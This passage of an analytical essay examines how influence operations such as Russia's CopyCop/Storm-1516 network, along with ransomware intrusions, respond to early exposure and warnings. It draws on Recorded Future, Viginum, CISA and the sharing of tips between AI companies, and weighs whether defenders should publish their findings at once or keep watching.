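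The follow-up, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), found 120 new web addresses. The operators had registered nearly all of them between 10 and 12 May, within three days of the first report. The table adds later counts from Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) and The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026).

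| Period | Sites | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 May 2024 | 12 | United States, Britain, France |
| May 2024 | 120 new | United States |
| January to September 2025 | Over 300 new | France, Germany, United States |
| April 2026 | "Hundreds" | Not broken down |

Adding up the rows doesn't give a current total, because some older sites have gone offline. The counts also include many sites that did nothing important. Of 35 American-themed sites that the operators registered in January 2025, only six had carried their own false stories or attracted any mention on social media by September, while the other 29 only republished rewritten news.

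The operators had probably planned to expand anyway, and Recorded Future's first report may only have affected when they did it. The timing suggests that they were replacing the sites the report had exposed, but they registered ten new addresses for every site in it, and many of the new names, such as "Red State Report", suited the coming American presidential election.

The network also had a sponsor that bad publicity was unlikely to discourage. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) describes data that hackers took from Dougan's devices. In 2022 and 2023, a man who reportedly belongs to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for his fake websites. The data also confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, financed him. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard,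 2026) traces his work for the think tank back to 2021, long before the network grew to twelve sites and then to 120.

Early exposure can make a test harder to evaluate even when it doesn't stop the operation. The operators had measured visits to their first sites with Matomo, an analytics program that Recorded Future used to find more of the network. The new sites didn't use it, so the operators lost their detailed visitor figures. Nothing published shows that they treated the first twelve sites as a pilot, but comparing sites would have been harder after May 2024.

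The operators also protected themselves against other countermeasures. In 2024 they very likely used OpenAI's models, but by 2025 they were running modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers, where no AI company could ban them. The quality of the articles seems to have suffered, as some contained model-generated requests for clearer instructions. In March 2025, the operators also began copying their French sites to second addresses, so that closing one address would not remove the site.

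Political penalties didn't end the operation either. The European Union sanctioned Dougan in 2025, and the German government summoned the Russian ambassador that December. In 2026, the campaign tried to stir up voters before two German state elections, according to Hock. CopyCop is also called Storm-1516, though some researchers use that name for the wider campaign that the sites support. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) found the operation spreading four false stories about the Baltic states between 30 July and 17 August.

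The audience has grown as well. In June 2024, the new sites' AI-written articles got little or no attention on social media. The Economist reported that between January 2025 and February 2026, NewsGuard, an American service that investigates disinformation, counted 20 false Storm-1516 claims in France, with 194 million views in total. A French official told the magazine that the campaign now pays cooperative accounts per click, so the views partly reflect its budget.

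The Pravda network, another group of Russian propaganda sites, also survived exposure. Viginum, the French government's agency against foreign disinformation, had identified it as Portal Kombat by February 2024. Its sites were spreading CopyCop's stories that spring, and in September 2025 Recorded Future judged that it was probably producing more material than CopyCop. This shows that the network remained very productive, but not how much it had grown since Viginum exposed it.

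### Operations that stayed small

It is harder to find a well-documented influence operation that defenders exposed while it was small and that never came back. Researchers seldom write a follow-up when nothing happens, so operations that return, like CopyCop, are probably overrepresented. Stop News, which OpenAI exposed in October 2024, returned but still had few followers on X ten months later.

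France had more encouraging results in its municipal elections of March 2026. Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, says in an interview in Pédech (2026), *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that the four foreign operations the agency detected did not spread beyond their own accounts and websites. She partly credits public exposure and the technical information Viginum shared with platforms. One of the four was Storm-1516. Another, which Viginum calls Hydras Danbau, was new to the agency but already had more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites.

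Dhiver's explanation is plausible, but her agency is judging its own work, and the material may also have been weak. Storm-1516's other activity in France that winter offers a rough comparison. On 5 February, it published a fake story linking President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The story had over a million views when the site closed later that day. Before the municipal elections, the same campaign claimed that a candidate for mayor of Paris would turn the Centre Pompidou, a museum, into a migrant shelter. That story flopped, according to The Economist. Both stories had the same operators and faced the same French agency, so the subject probably explains some of the difference, since a scandal about the president interests more people than a candidate's plans for a museum.

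### Warnings to ransomware victims

The strongest case for acting on early warnings comes from ransomware. Criminals who break into a network often need time before they can steal and encrypt its files. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, runs a programme that warns organisations of the break-in during this interval. It developed the programme with help from security researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies, according to CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023).

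CISA warned more than 60 organisations of intrusions in the first months of 2023. Many of them dealt with the intrusion before the criminals encrypted or stole any data, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency sent over 1,200 notices over the whole year, including more than 150 to American healthcare organisations, and shared 294 alerts with 27 partner countries. *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic*, CISA's announcement of the warning programme, mentions ransomware attacks that forced schools to close and hospitals to divert patients.

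DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that CISA has sent more than 4,300 notices since late 2022, which may have prevented an estimated $9 billion in economic damage, or about $2.1 million per notice. The estimate depends on how many recipients would otherwise have suffered an attack, how many acted in time and how much each would have lost. If half of them would have avoided an attack anyway or read the notice too late, the benefit would be about $4.5 billion at the same average loss. That is still a lot for a programme that consists largely of emails and phone calls.

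These warnings have several advantages over a warning about a possible influence campaign. The intruder is already in the network, so CISA doesn't have to guess what a small test might lead to. The notice goes to one organisation, which can remove the intruder without anyone else's permission. A false alarm takes the recipient some hours to check, whereas a platform that acts on a false alarm can silence someone who has done nothing wrong.

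CISA could also make the missing comparison more easily than a platform could. It could record how long each notice took to arrive and check whether organisations that heard within a few hours suffered fewer attacks than those that heard after two days. Delays caused by a wrong phone number or a public holiday would be especially informative, because they have little to do with how well an organisation protects itself. The comparison would still not show whether criminals who lose one victim attack another instead.

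The notices come early in an individual attack, but not necessarily in a campaign. A criminal group can trigger one with its fiftieth victim as easily as with its first. The programme therefore provides good evidence that a specific warning can help a victim, but little evidence about whether defenders can stop an operation by catching its pilot.

The programme's condition in 2026 is uncertain. Patel reports in *CISA's Ransomware Early Warning Program Lost Its Architect* that David Stern, who had led the programme, resigned on 19 December 2025 rather than accept a forced transfer to the federal disaster agency in Boston. Patel also reports that 40 per cent of CISA's posts were vacant, and advises companies to stop relying on government warnings. The programme could survive Stern's departure, but it depends on researchers who trust someone at the agency enough to call when they notice an intrusion,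 and such relationships are hard to hand over.

### How a tip reaches someone who can use it

The defender who first notices an operation often can't stop it, but another defender can. OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, meaning that someone OpenAI had acted against before was back. Anthropic then looked for related activity in Kenya and found a user having Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50. Many of them praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices.

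Without the tip, Anthropic might easily have mistaken the activity for marketing, because the user ran the same process for Kenyan shops and brands. A good tip eases the base-rate problem, since investigators can start with a few suspicious accounts instead of millions of ordinary ones. The case also shows a limit of bans by a single company, because the user had apparently returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI's earlier action and was also using Claude.

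Tips also come from outside the industry, like the one from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner about the radio operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also shares information with others. After banning the 29 accounts of the Bangladeshi fake-news operation, it gave its findings to the platforms that carried the videos. It expects the operator to open new accounts and has built detectors for them.

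On 7 January 2026, France set up a more formal arrangement, an election protection network that brings together Viginum, the interior ministry, the media regulator and other authorities. During the municipal campaign, the network published weekly bulletins about foreign operations. According to Pédech's interview, Viginum cannot order platforms to remove anything, so it points out fake accounts that break a platform's own rules, and the platform decides what to do. Dhiver describes this cooperation as particularly effective during the elections.

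A weekly bulletin can inform voters, but it is too slow for many attacks. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days would have finished before the next issue. The fake Epstein story spread even faster. The operators had put the name and photograph of Le Parisien reporter Victor Cousin on it, and NewsGuard warned him at 1:22 a.m. The site was shut down the same day, but the story still reached a million views.

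In that case, the operators had prepared 91 other fake articles under Cousin's name to make him look like a regular contributor. If Cousin or his newspaper had routinely searched for his name on unfamiliar sites, they might have found these articles before the important one appeared. Such a search would take very little effort and, unlike a platform's detectors, wouldn't require access to anyone's private data.

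### Publish or keep watching?

Once defenders find a small operation, they can expose it immediately or keep watching it. Viginum favours early exposure, before a false claim gains momentum. Cousin told The Economist that because the agency publicised the Epstein story quickly, the press reported on the deception more than on the accusation. Recorded Future also recommends persistent public exposure, partly because fact-checks can appear alongside the false claims in search results and AI chatbots' answers.

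But publicity can give operators what they want. Dhiver says the pro-Russian operations in France aim less to convince people of particular stories than to get people talking about them and blur the line between true and false. A government that announced every fake video with very few views would help the operators. The Centre Pompidou story probably reached more people through articles about Russian disinformation than it would have by itself.

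Operators also learn from publication how investigators found them, as CopyCop's abandonment of Matomo suggests. Investigators can learn more by watching for longer. OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead because the user could still use ChatGPT two weeks after the refusal. Whether or not OpenAI left the account open on purpose, it would not have obtained the status report, the hashtags or the figure of almost 200 removed accounts if it had banned the user immediately. The delay did little harm because hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts.

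Whether investigators should publish now or wait depends on how much time they have. Suppose they have found 20 of a network's 100 accounts and need eight more weeks to find the rest. If they publish now, the platform removes the 20, but the operators hide the other 80, which stay active for another year. That leaves 4,160 account-weeks of activity (80 × 52). If they wait, all 100 accounts run for eight weeks before the platform removes them, which totals 800 account-weeks. But if an election is two weeks away and only activity before the vote matters, publishing is better because it leaves 160 account-weeks, compared with 200 if they wait.

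This example assumes that the operators can't replace the accounts they lose. CopyCop's operators registered about 120 addresses in three days, and even a complete takedown may only briefly interrupt people who can do that. In such cases, warning readers and likely targets makes more sense than waiting for a full list of sites.

Defenders can also warn different people at different times. OpenAI could alert Anthropic, and CISA can alert a hospital, without telling the public or the operator. A public report can follow later and leave out the clue that led to the discovery, but then other researchers can't check the finding or use the same clue to look for more sites. After CopyCop dropped Matomo, Recorded Future found the new sites partly through image files that the operators had reused with the same long names, and it published that clue too.
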